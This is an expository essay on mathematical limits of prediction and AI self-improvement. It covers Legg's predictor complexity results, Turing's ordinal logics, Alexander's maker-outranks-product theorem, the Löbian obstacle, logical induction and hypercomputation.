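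The alternating predictor does very badly on most other sequences, so it is not simply better than the frequency rule. But we can combine the two in a new predictor that starts by giving them equal weight, then shifts weight towards whichever has predicted better. A standard way to score a predictor gives it a loss of 1 bit if it assigned probability 1/2 to what happened, 2 bits for 1/4, 3 bits for 1/8 and so on. A bound that Sterkenburg proves for such mixtures implies that the new predictor's total loss on any sequence is at most 1 bit more than that of either rule. After 100 alternating bits, the frequency rule has a total loss of about 103 bits, and the mixture has a loss of at most 1.

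A program can carry out this improvement on any predictor that always halts. It builds the defeating sequence and adds a rule that predicts it. The new predictor is never more than 1 bit worse than the old one, and on the defeating sequence its advantage grows without limit. This improver is much like the program that adds one to its output, and each application may achieve just as little, because it adds a rule for only one more sequence out of infinitely many.

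A mixture of all computable predictors would meet Putnam's first demand, but it is not computable. Solomonoff induction, the best-known proposal of this kind, is not computable either. Allowing predictors that are only limit-computable does not help, because Putnam's argument also applies to them when it is given a halting oracle.

### Strong predictors have to be complex

No program can predict every sequence, and the computer scientist Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no simple program can predict even every reasonably simple one. He measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string or sequence. A million alternating bits have low complexity, since a short program can print "10" half a million times. Most strings of a million random-looking bits have no description much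 shorter than themselves. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, because a program of fixed length can translate one language into another.

Legg's predictors output a definite 0 or 1 and may use unlimited time and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it is always right from some point on. For any predictor p, a short piece of extra code can run p and output the opposite of each prediction, producing a sequence that p always gets wrong. If p is 1,000 bits long and the extra code takes 50 bits, that sequence has a complexity of at most 1,050 bits, so p cannot learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,050 bits. In general, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more.

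Such predictors exist, and Legg shows how to build one. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that go on printing bits forever. The predictor contains h. To predict the next bit after k bits, it runs all the programs side by side until h of them have printed k + 1 bits, then uses the next bit from the first one whose output matches the data so far. Eventually only the h endless programs print enough bits, and the predictor settles on a correct one. Without h, it could not determine when to stop waiting for the rest. Writing h down takes about n bits, so the predictor is hardly longer than the minimum.

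The difficulty is knowing what those bits are. Storing them would be easy, since a one-gigabyte file holds 8 billion bits. The number h summarises which of a huge set of programs run forever, and no program can compute it for every n. Legg notes that a predictor cannot learn this kind of information by observing the sequence.

### Predictors that nobody can prove strong

For every n, there are programs that learn to predict all sequences of complexity up to n. But Legg proves that for any suitable set of axioms there is a number m such that, when n is above m, the axioms cannot prove that any specific program has this ability.

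Suppose the axioms prove only truths, and suppose they prove that some program can learn to predict every computable sequence of complexity up to n = 1,000,000 bits. A search program could then go through all possible proofs, stop at the first one that establishes such a claim, and output the predictor it concerns. The search program needs the axioms, the code for listing proofs, and the number 1,000,000, which together might take a few thousand bits, so it would be a short description of the predictor. But a predictor that strong has a complexity of about a million bits and therefore has no short description, so the proof cannot exist. Legg estimates that m, the value of n above which no such proof exists, is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

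He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He extends this to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards. Under the theorem, a developer could still come across a strong predictor by trial and error, but could not prove from those axioms how strong it is. No finite series of tests could replace the proof, because the claim covers infinitely many sequences.

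The sequences behind this result are also extremely hard to produce. Legg proves that one short program learns every sequence whose nth bit, beyond some point, always takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. Only sequences that keep exceeding this limit can require a complex predictor. The limit is above 10³⁰ steps by the hundredth bit, so nobody will ever see much of such a sequence. The short program is also impractical, because it predicts by running every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. At n = 50, that takes about 5 × 10³⁰ steps for a single bit.

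A version of the result with time limits is more relevant in practice. Legg points out that his argument works for any measure of computational resources under which reversing one bit takes little. If a predictor takes one second per bit, some sequence that takes barely more than a second per bit to generate will make it get every bit wrong. A predictor must therefore use more than a given amount of computation to predict every sequence that amount can generate.

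### Artificial tasks and useful designs

*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) points out that Blum's functions were constructed to prove his theorem and that nobody would otherwise want to compute them. It contrasts them with the wide class of problems for which Levin's search is optimal up to a constant. But the encyclopedia article *Blum's speedup theorem* cites a result that almost all computable yes-or-no tasks allow such speed-up, in a topological sense of "almost all". Almost all real numbers are irrational in the same sense, although the numbers we use for prices and populations are rational. The result therefore leaves open whether the tasks people care about allow speed-up.

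For some natural tasks, nobody knows whether a best program exists. One such task is confirming that a logical formula is true under every assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables. Monroe, in *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability*, shows that an endless speed-up for tasks like this one, on infinitely many inputs, is equivalent to a time-limited version of the statement that no program recognises every machine that never halts. Proving either would also prove P ≠ NP, the open conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable answers have no quick solution, so it may be a long time before anyone knows whether this task has a best program.

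Even where speed-up occurs, a developer may never benefit. Van Emde Boas mentions the objection that a program which is faster only on inputs above 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is worthless in practice. A larger table can make the speed-up begin at smaller inputs, but it also makes the program longer. He reports a theorem by Claus-Peter Schnorr that no computable rule can limit both the length of the faster program and the number of inputs on which it fails to be much faster.

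Any finite set of inputs does have a best program, because the total number of steps is a whole number, so some correct program has the smallest total. If developers judge AI designs by their total running time on a fixed list of tasks, and require correct answers, one design is at least as fast as all the others. That design may be just a table of answers, and it may be that no one can find it, but Blum's theorem gives no reason to expect an endless series of faster designs for a fixed list.

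The sequences that defeat predictors are artificial in a different way, since each is built from the predictor it defeats. The weather doesn't depend on the program used to forecast it, but an opponent's choices might. In a game where one player guesses whether the other will choose 0 or 1, an opponent who can run a copy of the guesser's program wins every round. The guesser can prevent this by flipping a coin, but then wins only half the time. Putnam's argument is thus a realistic description of some contests between AI systems whose code is public, but not of most scientific prediction.

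When no opponent controls the data, a predictor's success depends on how well its assumptions fit the data. Sterkenburg argues that every computable learning method has an inductive bias, a preference for some patterns over others, that helps with some data and hurts with other data. He discusses a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who randomly sampled neural networks' weights and found that the networks tended to compute functions with short descriptions. Much real-world data also has short descriptions, which may help explain why neural networks learn it so well. Sterkenburg considers this only a starting point, and advises researchers to work out which data a method's bias suits instead of trying to approximate a universal predictor.

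## Whether a system can knowingly build a successor that knows more

A consistent set of axioms for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but a program can easily write a stronger set by copying the old axioms and adding the statement that they are consistent. If the old axioms are true, so is the new one, and the enlarged set proves something the old set could not. For example, adding "ZF is consistent" to ZF set theory settles whether the 215-state machine halts.

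A system that reasons from axioms could use this step to build a successor that knows more than it does, and the successor could do the same. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing investigated how far such repetition can go towards avoiding the effects of Gödel's theorem. Each new theory adds an axiom stating that the previous one is consistent. A program can then combine the axioms of all the finite stages into a single theory. Gödel's theorem applies to this theory too, so a further stage can add an axiom stating that it is consistent, and the process continues.

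The step that Turing studied most closely adds slightly more. For every statement S, it adds the axiom "if the old theory proves S, then S". When S is "0 = 1", the axiom implies that the old theory is consistent, because 0 = 1 is false. Logicians call such axioms reflection principles.

### Counting past the whole numbers

Ordinals number the stages of this process. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other whole numbers. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on up to ω + ω, or ω·2. The ordinal ω² comes after ω·2, ω·3 and so on, and the ordinals continue far beyond it. A decreasing sequence of ordinals always ends, although an increasing one can go on forever. For example, a sequence that decreases from ω must go next to a whole number, and if that number is a billion, at most a billion steps remain.

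A program can only work with an infinite stage through a finite text that stands for it, called an ordinal notation. One notation for ω is a program that prints notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Many programs do this, so ω has many notations, and different notations can lead to different theories at stage ω.

Turing proved that no program can determine, for every text, whether it is a genuine notation. If the starting axioms are true, every theory built on a genuine notation is also true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* explains. A text that only looks like a notation may lead to a theory that proves false statements.

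### Notations that contain the answer

Turing considered statements of the form "every whole number passes this test", where a program can carry out the test. He proved that every true statement of this kind has a notation for ω + 1 whose theory proves it. Goldbach's conjecture is of this form, so if it is true, such a notation exists for it.

A program a prints notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Before printing each one, it checks whether the next even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If it finds one that is not, it prints a text b, constructed to stand one step above itself. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, a never prints b, so a is a notation for ω.

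The theory at the next stage can prove the conjecture because it assumes that the theory for a is consistent. If there were an exception, the theory for a would include the theory for b. Because b is one step above itself, its theory would contain the statement of its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem any such theory is inconsistent. The theory for a would then be inconsistent too, contrary to the assumption.

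This proof gives no reason to believe the conjecture. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, a is not a notation, and the resulting theory is inconsistent but still proves the conjecture. We can trust the proof only if we know that a is a notation, which requires knowing that the conjecture is true. Turing made the same point about Fermat's last theorem, then unproved, and remarked that his completeness theorem "as usual is of no value".

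Turing also conjectured that his method would reach every truth about whole numbers, including statements of the form "for every x there is a y". According to *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024), Feferman's *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories* (1962) refuted the conjecture for Turing's step but proved it for a stronger one. The stronger step adds, for every property, the axiom "for every number n, if the old theory proves that n has the property, then n has it". For any given arithmetical truth, some notation then leads from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, to a proof of that truth.

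The stages needed are surprisingly low. Pakhomov and colleagues prove that ω + 1 is enough for any true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …", if we allow any computable ordering as a notation. Two more alternations of "there is" and "for every" raise this to ω² + 1, and so on. They regard these upper limits as a negative result, because the stage at which a truth appears therefore does not measure its strength. The difficult information can be in the notation, as it is in the program a.

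Choosing a single notation for each stage in advance does not make the process mechanical. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) describes Feferman's result that some such sequences of notations lead to every truth of arithmetic, but identifying one is harder than identifying the truths themselves. Other sequences have simpler definitions, but theories built along them can fully decide only problems that a program could already solve, as Kreisel proves in *Which number theoretic problems can be solved in recursive progressions on Π11-paths*.

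### Intuition and ingenuity

Turing described mathematical reasoning as a combination of intuition and ingenuity. Intuition is making spontaneous judgements without conscious reasoning. Ingenuity is arranging statements, and perhaps diagrams, so that the intuitive steps in an argument are hard to doubt. Within a fixed set of axioms, a program can replace ingenuity with what Turing called "patience", by listing all the proofs until it reaches the right one.

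In Turing's system of growing theories, recognising that a text is a genuine notation takes intuition, and everything after that is mechanical. He wanted a logic that would make clear which steps rely on intuition and put as little strain on it as possible. He also wrote that intuitive judgements are "often but by no means invariably correct", so his account does not imply that people can recognise every notation.

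### Alexander's argument that makers outrank their products

The mathematician Samuel Alexander used notations to argue that an AI system cannot, on its own, design a more intelligent one. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) gives the formal proof, and *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) presents it informally for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

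Alexander starts from the idea that an AGI should be able to write AGIs. A program that prints programs has only some of this ability, since the programs it prints may print nothing. A program that prints program-printing programs goes one level further, but still stops there. Alexander therefore takes the smallest set of programs such that a program belongs to the set exactly when everything it prints belongs to it. He gives each program in the set the smallest ordinal larger than the ordinals of everything it prints. These are his first examples:

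| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| End | nothing | 0 |
| Print "End" | the program for 0 | 1 |
| Print the program for 1 | the program for 1 | 2 |
| Start with the text "End"; forever print the text, then put it inside another "Print" command | the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on | ω |
| Print the program for ω | the program for ω | ω + 1 |

"End" belongs to the set because it prints nothing, and so prints nothing from outside the set. The other members then qualify one after another. No program prints exactly the members of this set. If one did, it would be a member itself, so it would print itself and have an ordinal larger than its own.

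Alexander's idealised agents know only true things and every logical consequence of what they know, and a program that ran forever could list all their knowledge. An agent's intelligence level is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which it recognises a notation. If an agent recognises the notations for 0 to 4 and no others, its level is 5. If it recognises notations for all the whole numbers but for nothing larger, its level is ω.

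Suppose an agent X creates an agent Y, and X knows both Y's code and that everything Y knows is true. Alexander proves that X's level is then higher than Y's:

1. From Y's code, X can write a program P that prints every program Y would ever identify as a notation.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that P prints only notations.
3. A program that prints only notations is itself a notation, so X knows that P is one.
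4. P's ordinal is the smallest one larger than all those Y knows, which is Y's level. X knows a notation for it, so X's own level is higher.

X does not have to run Y or P for this. In reply to the objection that simulating Y might take too much computation, Alexander points out that a program can manipulate and reason about code without executing it. The theorem also covers a system that rewrites itself, if the old version knows the new version's code and knows that the new version is truthful. It also covers a maker that picks one of several designs at random, if the maker knows that every design it might pick would be truthful.

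If Y creates a third agent under the same conditions, that agent has a lower level than Y, and so on. Decreasing sequences of ordinals always end, so no such line of agents can go on forever. Alexander compares this to the Knight–Darwin law in biology, under which no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation. He concluded in 2019 that an intelligence explosion, "if not ruled out, is at least not a foregone conclusion".

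The theorem does not limit how long a line can last. After an agent of level ω, the next agent could have level one billion, which allows a billion more generations.

### What the measure captures

Alexander argues that naming larger and larger ordinals requires pattern-matching, creativity and generalisation, though he doesn't claim to have found the one true measure of intelligence. Someone who keeps adding 1 to ω will never reach ω·2 unless they notice the pattern and write a program that jumps past the whole sequence. He conjectures that each such jump requires more intelligence than the last. The measure has no upper limit, because for every agent there are ordinals that it cannot reach.

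But an agent can reach a high level by learning a single fact. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent learns from a trusted mathematics professor that a much larger ordinal, ε₀, exists, and concludes that a certain program is a notation for it. The agent's level may rise far above ω², although it has invented nothing. A brilliant chemist who had never studied ordinals could rank below a short program that printed notations up to ε₀. The level also depends on what an agent would list if it ran forever, so two agents could produce identical lists for a thousand years and still differ in level.

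Alexander points out that his conclusion about endless lines does not depend on using ordinals to measure intelligence. An agent X endorses Y if X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful, and no endless line of these idealised agents exists in which each endorses the next. This is a stronger reason to take his result seriously, but the argument then depends mainly on the claim that makers endorse what they make.

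### Whether makers know that their products are truthful

Alexander argues that a designer who wants a highly intelligent product will want it to believe no mathematical falsehoods. But the designer can want this without knowing that the product meets that standard. The developers of a neural network have all of its weights, and so know its code, but they do not know that everything it would ever assert about mathematics is true. The Darwin Gödel Machine also keeps new agents based on their test scores, without establishing that they are truthful.

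The following example, which is not Alexander's, shows that a maker without this knowledge can build a product that outranks it. Suppose X is truthful and has a copy of its own code. X writes a program P that prints every notation X would ever list. X then builds Y, which has all of X's knowledge plus the statement "P is a notation". This statement is true because X lists only genuine notations, so Y is truthful too. P's ordinal equals X's level, so Y's level is higher than X's.

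X has built Y by a mechanical procedure, and Y is more intelligent than X by Alexander's measure. His theorem does not prevent a maker from building such an agent, but it does prevent the maker from knowing that the agent is truthful.

The same limit applies to exact copies. An agent that knew both its own code and its own truthfulness would have to outrank itself, which is impossible. William Reinhardt proved in 1985 that no idealised agent of this kind can know both. An AGI that knows its own code can print a copy of itself, as Alexander notes, but it cannot know that the copy is truthful. Since it can still make its equal this way, certifying that a program is truthful is evidently not necessary for making it.

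### Joint makers, learning and speed

According to Alexander, two agents could get around the theorem by collaborating. Each could write part of a third agent's code and keep it secret from the other. Neither would know the whole code, so the theorem would not apply, and the third agent could outrank both. He suggests that this supports research on multi-agent systems, and that limiting the variety of AGIs might make them easier to control.

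However, the loophole works by withholding information from the makers rather than combining their abilities. Two cooperating programs on one computer are equivalent to a single larger program. An observer who knew both makers' code and truthfulness could deduce the product's code and truthfulness, and would outrank it. Alexander himself notes that if a single earlier agent created both makers and could make the same deduction, the product would rank below that agent. Restricting the world to one AGI would also not stop it from building an uncertified successor by the mechanical construction above.

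A product can also learn things after its maker has finished it. Alexander replies that the product has made only finitely many observations at any moment, so we could tell the maker what they were before comparing the two. But this compares the product with a better-informed maker. If nobody passes on the observations, the product may overtake its maker. The maker would also have to know that what the product learned was true. If a professor had taught the product a false theorem about ordinals, the product would no longer be truthful.

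Alexander's measure ignores speed. He acknowledges that a product might work so much faster than its maker that it solves more problems in practice, even though the knowledge of successive generations "must degenerate" by his measure. This is a large omission for a developer, because a successor that finds a proof in a minute instead of a century can be far more useful than its maker, even if both would list the same theorems given unlimited time.

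### Ewert's halting detectors

The computer scientist Winston Ewert has similarly claimed that a program can build only halting detectors weaker than itself. A halting detector here is a program that tries to determine whether other programs halt. It may fail to answer, but any answer it gives is correct.

Part of this claim is easy to justify. Suppose a program B prints only reliable halting detectors. We can write a detector C that runs B, puts each question to all of B's detectors in parallel, and gives the first answer it gets. C can then answer every question that any of those detectors can.

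A small addition makes C stronger than all of B's products. As in the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, we can write a program d that runs C to check whether d itself halts, then does the opposite of what C outputs. Either output would be wrong, so C never produces one, and d runs forever. Adding this fact to C gives a new detector that settles a case none of B's products could.

The strong detector in this argument is C with its addition, not B. B might consist only of the instruction "print D", where D is an excellent halting detector. B would then build D without answering any halting questions itself. Ewert's claim holds only if we also credit B with everything that someone could do by running its products. On that reading, the claim does not rule out a simple program producing a powerful detector.

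The assumption that all B's products are reliable plays the same role as knowledge of truthfulness in Alexander's theorem. The program that lists all programs prints every halting detector, including detectors stronger than any we could name, but it also prints unreliable ones. If C ran all of these programs, it would get wrong answers, so the difficulty is again in recognising the good designs.

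Outside information can also make a detector stronger than its maker. A detector that receives the five-state Busy Beaver value can settle every five-state machine. A maker without that value may not be able to, even if it wrote the rest of the detector's code. Two makers can each contribute facts the other lacks, so their joint product can be stronger than either maker, though not stronger than a program that combines both makers. Comparing detectors by which questions they eventually answer ignores speed, as Alexander's measure does.

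### Löb's theorem

A system faces a related problem even if it tries only to prove that its successor's conclusions are trustworthy, without measuring the successor's intelligence. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, makes such a proof difficult. Let T be Peano arithmetic. For any sentence S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T already proves S.

Pakhomov and colleagues note that this is essentially a reformulation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S". Then T with the added axiom "not S" proves that T does not prove S. If T does not prove S, adding "not S" to T causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must therefore be inconsistent, which means that T proves S.

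So T cannot prove the general principle that whatever T proves is true. If it could, it would prove every statement, including "0 = 1". A stronger set of axioms cannot prove this principle about itself either, if it is consistent and a program can list it.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies this to an AI system that acts only on proof. Suppose the system is deciding whether to hand control of a reactor to a successor that will open a valve only if it can prove from the axioms T that opening it is safe. The original system, which also reasons from T, can prove that if the successor opens the valve, then T proves that opening it is safe. To approve the successor, it must conclude that opening the valve is safe, and the missing step is that whatever T proves is true.

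This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even though the successor uses exactly the same axioms and rule as the original. Like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the original system relies on proof to approve a change, but here the proof would have to cover reasoning the successor has not yet done.

### Ways around the obstacle by proof

The original system can approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms. Turing's step produces a stronger and a weaker theory of this kind, because the new theory contains the axiom "if the old theory proves S, then S" for every statement S. A system that reasons from the theory at stage 1,000 can therefore approve a successor that uses stage 999, which can approve one that uses stage 998. After 1,000 handovers, the successor has only the axioms of stage 0.

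As in Alexander's lines of agents, starting at an infinite stage such as ω allows any finite number of generations but not an endless line. Logicians have constructed endless descending chains of theories, but Alexander says these work only in languages weaker than the one his agents use.

Losing a stage at each handover might matter little in practice. Stage 999 can prove that stage 998 is consistent, which stage 998 cannot prove itself, but the two may be equally good at proving facts about pumps and valves. If stage 0 is Peano arithmetic, even the last successor could still do most ordinary reasoning about programs.

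A system can also avoid relying on its successor's proofs if the successor's design limits its actions. For example, the last step in a motor controller can cap the speed it requests. The obstacle remains for tasks where nobody can describe all the acceptable actions in advance, which is often the reason for wanting a more capable successor.

### Trust with probabilities

A system can avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem if it can accept high probability instead of proof. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2013) considers a language that can describe the probabilities of its own statements. It proves that these probabilities can be assigned consistently so that whenever a statement's probability lies strictly between a and b, the claim that it lies between a and b has probability 1. For example, if a statement has probability 0.7, the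 claim that its probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71 has probability 1.

The system can know its own probabilities only approximately. Let G be the statement "the probability of G is less than 1/2". If the system gave G probability 0.4, it would be certain that this probability was below 1/2, so it would have to give G probability 1. If it gave G probability 0.6, it would be certain that this probability was above 1/2, so it would have to give G probability 0. Every value except 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so G must have probability exactly 1/2. The system is then certain that the value is very close to 1/2, but it is uncertain whether the value is slightly below.

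This result avoids the contradiction, but no program can compute such probabilities for all statements of arithmetic. Statements the axioms prove would have probability 1, and statements they refute would have probability 0. A program that could always tell whether a probability was nearer to 1 or 0 could therefore separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, which logicians have proved no program can do.

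*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave an algorithm that assigns probabilities to statements and revises them every day. We can think of each probability as the market price of a share that pays 1 dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm sets these prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy and a limited budget can make unlimited profits.

Many useful properties follow from this one requirement. For instance, the method learns to give a probability near 1, on day n, to the statement that no proof of 2ⁿ symbols or fewer derives a contradiction from its axioms. It also learns to rely on its later probabilities. If it gives a high probability today to the prediction that in a year it will put a statement above 90%, it already gives that statement a probability of about 90% or more.

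This is close to what a system needs to approve a successor that runs the same method for longer. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, and they do not determine how many days a particular judgement will take to become reliable. The method is also far too slow to use. Self-trust does not automatically extend to a successor with a different design, which the system would still have to assess from evidence.

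### Successors that settle more questions

In the preprint *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) propose using incompleteness to drive self-improvement. They object that the Gödel machine can replace its axioms only with theorems that follow from them. In their design, a system that fails to settle a question can adopt new axioms that settle it. Every stage leaves some statement that its axioms can neither prove nor refute, so the process never runs out of questions. This part of the argument is correct, and the same is true of each of Turing's stages.

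Hegelich and colleagues also propose a way to learn from failed proofs. An attempt to prove a statement may reduce it to several smaller ones, which can suggest new axioms to consider. But they acknowledge that the system cannot tell in advance whether its current axioms can never settle a question or just haven't settled it yet. If it gives up after a million steps, it may adopt a new axiom for a question that the old axioms would have answered one step later.

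A bigger problem is that the conditions for a successor do not require its axioms to be true. The new theory has to be consistent, be able to describe the old one, have axioms that a program can list, and settle an open question. If ZF is consistent, then ZF plus the axiom "ZF is inconsistent" meets all of these conditions. The new theory is consistent because ZF cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot refute the new axiom. But it gives the wrong answer to the question of whether ZF is consistent.

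Hegelich and colleagues accept that a new theory may fail, and they rely on a higher level of the system to choose among candidates. That level faces the difficulty Turing assigned to intuition, because no program can check every theory for consistency, and a consistent theory can still be false.

They also argue that a fixed program with a fixed starting state cannot keep producing new information that has no shorter description. This is correct for a closed system, because a 1,000-bit program and the number of steps it has run are enough to reconstruct its whole history. They propose an external memory that preserves earlier ideas, but this adds such information only if something outside the system writes to it. Even then, the information need not be knowledge. Recording a million coin flips would almost certainly add nearly a million bits of information, but the system would only get better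 at recalling those flips.

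## What a successor beyond computation would be

A non-computable successor would perform a task that no program can perform. A system that keeps adopting stronger axioms doesn't qualify if a program can list the axioms, because the system is then still a program. The standard mathematical model of a non-computable system is the oracle machine from Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, which can pause its ordinary steps, query an oracle and continue with the answer. Turing didn't explain how the oracle worked, except to say that it could not be a machine.

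Mathematicians use oracles to compare tasks that no program can perform. Task B is computable relative to task A if some program with an oracle for A can perform B. For example, the halting problem and the Busy Beaver numbers are each computable relative to the other, so an oracle for one is as powerful as an oracle for the other. Logicians say such tasks have the same Turing degree.

Some degrees cannot be ranked against each other. Lu notes that there are pairs of tasks where neither is computable relative to the other. Two non-computable successors could therefore each do something the other could not, and neither would be better overall.

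### What a halting oracle would add

A program with a halting oracle could settle Goldbach's conjecture with one query. It could also determine whether Antihydra halts and whether the 215-state machine ever finds a contradiction in ZF set theory.

A halting oracle would also make a perfect gate possible for some scores. The simple score that Moser and colleagues use depends only on whether a program outputs 1. To compute this score, the gate would construct a second program that runs the first and halts exactly when the output is 1, then use the oracle to check whether the second program halts. This gate would be sound and complete for all ordinary programs. But if candidates could use the oracle too, one of them could defeat this gate just as an ordinary program defeats an ordinary gate.

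Oracle machines cannot solve their own halting problem. *Zeno machines and hypercomputation* (Potgieter, 2004) suggests that every reasonable model of computation has its own halting problem that it cannot solve.

Some open questions seem to need more than a halting oracle. The Collatz conjecture says that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, leads to 1 from every positive whole number. One query to the oracle settles whether a given starting number reaches 1. To settle the whole conjecture in the same way as Goldbach's, we would write a program that queries the oracle about each starting number in turn and halts at the first failure. That program is an oracle machine, and deciding whether such machines halt takes an oracle one level higher. These levels continue without end.

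### Code, data and tools are not enough

A system cannot become an oracle machine by rewriting itself, because one fixed program can simulate all the rewrites. Lu shows that a fixed body of training data doesn't help either, since a programmer could copy the data into an ordinary program that does whatever the trained system does. For example, a system that has learned the value of BB(5) can decide whether any five-state machine halts, but so can a short program that contains the number 47,176,870. A system that could obtain the correct value of BB(n) for any n could decide this for every machine, but that unlimited supply of values amounts to an oracle.

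Computable tools do not remove the limit either. Suppose an agent can consult a language model, with a time limit on each reply. A program can run the same model for the same time and reproduce every reply. The model may make the agent far more capable in practice, but it does not make any uncomputable task computable.

Lu gives an example in which infinitely many trivial tools would be enough. Tool 1 always prints "yes" if program 1 halts and always prints "no" if it doesn't, tool 2 does the same for program 2, and so on. Each tool is a one-line program, yet an agent that could consult any of them by number would have a halting oracle. No program could set up this collection, because choosing the right tool for every number would require solving the halting problem.

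Random coin flips would not let a machine answer every halting question reliably, even though an endless series of fair flips is, with probability 1, a sequence that no program can print. Suppose a machine that flips coins gave the right answer to every halting question with a probability of at least 2/3. A program could then simulate the machine on all possible flips in parallel, adding up the probabilities of the runs that had answered "halts" and, separately, of those that had answered "runs forever". One total would eventually pass 1/2, and that answer would be right. The program would therefore solve the halting problem without coins, which no program can do, so no such machine exists.

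A successor beyond computation would need a resource that the old system could not simulate. Lu calls the change a strict ascent if it meets three conditions: no program can perform a certain task with the old system's resources, the new system performs that task, and the new system's resources still allow everything that the old ones did. Without the third condition, a system could qualify by gaining one ability while losing another. The first condition is hard to establish because it covers every possible program.

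A strict ascent might happen without changing the code. For example, a program might only pass questions to whatever device is plugged into the computer. If someone replaced a pocket calculator with a halting oracle, the program would become a non-computable successor to its earlier self.

### The physical Church–Turing thesis

Whether such a device could exist is a question for physics. The original Church–Turing thesis concerns what a person can calculate by following rules, so it does not settle the question. The logician Robin Gandy pointed out that Turing's main argument relies on human limits, such as writing one symbol at a time. Parallel machines can change any number of symbols at once, so Gandy extended the analysis to cover them.

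In *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?*, Copeland and Shagrir (2019) distinguish three claims about physical systems. They take the labels "modest" and "bold" from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, and add "super-bold":

| Form of the thesis | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Modest | Every function that a physical computing system computes is computable by a Turing machine |
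| Bold | A Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy |
| Super-bold | A Turing machine can calculate every aspect of the behaviour of every physical system, to any chosen accuracy |

Gandy and Copeland each formulated modest versions. The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram independently proposed the bold version in 1985. The words "to any chosen accuracy" are needed because, as Deutsch noted, no Turing machine can perfectly simulate a classical system whose quantities vary continuously.

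A result about materials challenges the super-bold thesis. The spectral gap is the difference between a material's lowest energy level and the next one, and some materials have no gap. In 2015, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf proved that no algorithm can take any description of how neighbouring particles interact and always determine whether there is a gap. Their proof builds the halting problem into an infinite grid of atoms.

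This result would not help anyone build an oracle. A finite sample can look gapless and become gapped when enlarged, and no program can compute the size at which this happens. An experimenter would have to keep enlarging the sample without knowing when to stop, like someone waiting for a program to halt. A Turing machine may also be able to simulate every finite sample, in which case the result does not refute the bold thesis. The grid in the proof is also highly artificial.

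A proposed counterexample to the bold thesis uses the three-dimensional wave equation. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave can start in a computable state and develop into a non-computable one. Nobody knows whether the starting states are physically possible. Even if they are, Copeland and Shagrir think the modest thesis would still hold, because such a wave isn't computing anything.

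A non-computable successor would have to be a counterexample to the modest thesis. People would need to be able to give it a question of their choice and read off the answer, so a physical process that merely could not be simulated would not be enough. Copeland and Shagrir find "not a shred of evidence" that even the super-bold thesis is false in the actual universe, but consider it premature to assert that any of the three theses is true. The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* goes further and treats the impossibility of such devices as a hard limit on AI. It is reasonable to expect that they are impossible, but nobody has derived this from the laws of physics.

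### A computer beside a black hole

The simplest imaginary device of this kind is the Zeno machine, which takes half a minute for its first step, a quarter of a minute for its second, and so on. After one minute it has completed infinitely many steps, so it can report whether any given program halts. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) objects that the machine's parts would have to move faster than relativity allows, or become so small that quantum effects would interfere.

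General relativity suggests a way to do this without speeding up the computer. Time can pass at different rates for different travellers, and in a Malament–Hogarth spacetime the difference becomes infinite. One traveller's endless future lies entirely in the past of a point that another traveller reaches after a finite time. A computer travelling with the first could run forever at an ordinary speed, and the second could learn the outcome.

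Etesi and Németi (2002), in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, describe such a device using a rotating black hole. A computer orbits the hole while an observer falls in. To find out whether set theory is consistent, the computer lists the theorems of ZF with the axiom of choice and sends a coded signal if it ever derives a contradiction. Any signal arrives by the time the observer crosses the inner horizon, a boundary deep inside the hole. The observer can work out from the arrival time which theorem triggered the signal, then check that theorem to rule out a false alarm. If there is no genuine signal, set theory is consistent. The same arrangement would determine whether any given program halts.

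The black hole has to rotate or carry an electric charge. In a hole that does neither, the observer would hit the central singularity before the later signals arrived. A rotating hole has a ring-shaped singularity, and a suitable path misses it.

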